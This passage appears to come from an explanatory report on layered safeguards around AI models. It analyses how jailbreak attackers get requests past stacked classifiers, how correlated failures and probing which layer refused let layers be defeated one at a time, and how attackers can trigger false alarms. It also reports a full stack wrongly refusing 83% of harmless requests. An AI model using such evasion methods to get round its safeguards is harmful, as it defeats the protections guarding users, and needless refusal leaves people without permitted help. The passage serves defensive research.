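Suppose an attacker who works on one layer at a time can get 80 of 100 requests past the first layer and the same 80 past the second. Although the layers seem to share all their weaknesses, the success rate against the complete system could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. The attacker may have worded each request differently for each layer. If each layer stops every prompt written for the other, the pair blocks all of those prompts. An attacker who works against both layers at once might still find wording that defeats both.

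In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, calculations from the separate layers were too optimistic. The attacker succeeded against the complete stack more often than calculated in every case with enough data to compare. The complete stack also wrongly refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with a calculated 60%.

They then asked why the same requests tended to defeat different safeguards. When they ran the same attack twice against the unprotected model, the successes in the two runs had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Some requests were easier to get answered than others, and adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards, excluding pairs with the classifier. This is the same effect as the difficulty function, with an attacker's requests in place of a reactor's demands. In Yang's experiment, where no attacker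 adapted to the checks, difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses of two judges, depending on how Yang measured it.

An attacker might also want the guard to raise a false alarm. Someone who learns what makes a car's guard apply the brakes can stop the car in traffic. The false-alarm rate from a trial without attackers would not predict how often this happens.

### Raising the attacker's cost

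An attacker with unlimited time and no risk of being caught will eventually find an input that defeats both layers, if there is one. Most attackers have neither advantage, so a second layer can be valuable even if its failures depend on those of the first.

Let q be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and r the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker permanently locked out. If these stay the same from one attempt to the next:

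P(attacker succeeds before being locked out) = q / (q + (1 − q) × r)

If one attempt in ten gets past a single layer and 1% of failed attempts lead to a lockout, an attacker who keeps trying succeeds 92% of the time. Adding a second layer that stops 90% of the attempts that get past the first reduces this to 50%, and one that stops 99% reduces it to 9%. If failed attempts never led to a lockout, even the stronger second layer would only delay the attacker.

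The benefit also depends on what the attacker can learn from a failed attempt. A lock with two dials of 10,000 positions each has 100 million combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, a thief can set them one after the other and needs at most 20,000 tries. Layers around an AI system can lose their combined strength in the same way if an attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt and defeat the layers one at a time. The owner can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the attempt.

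A layer will hinder some attackers more than others. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, the separate classifier cut the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, even though the attacker could adapt to it. A second kind of attacker succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the first attacker's computing effort. A developer who tested only against the first attacker would have underestimated the second one's success rate by a factor of six.
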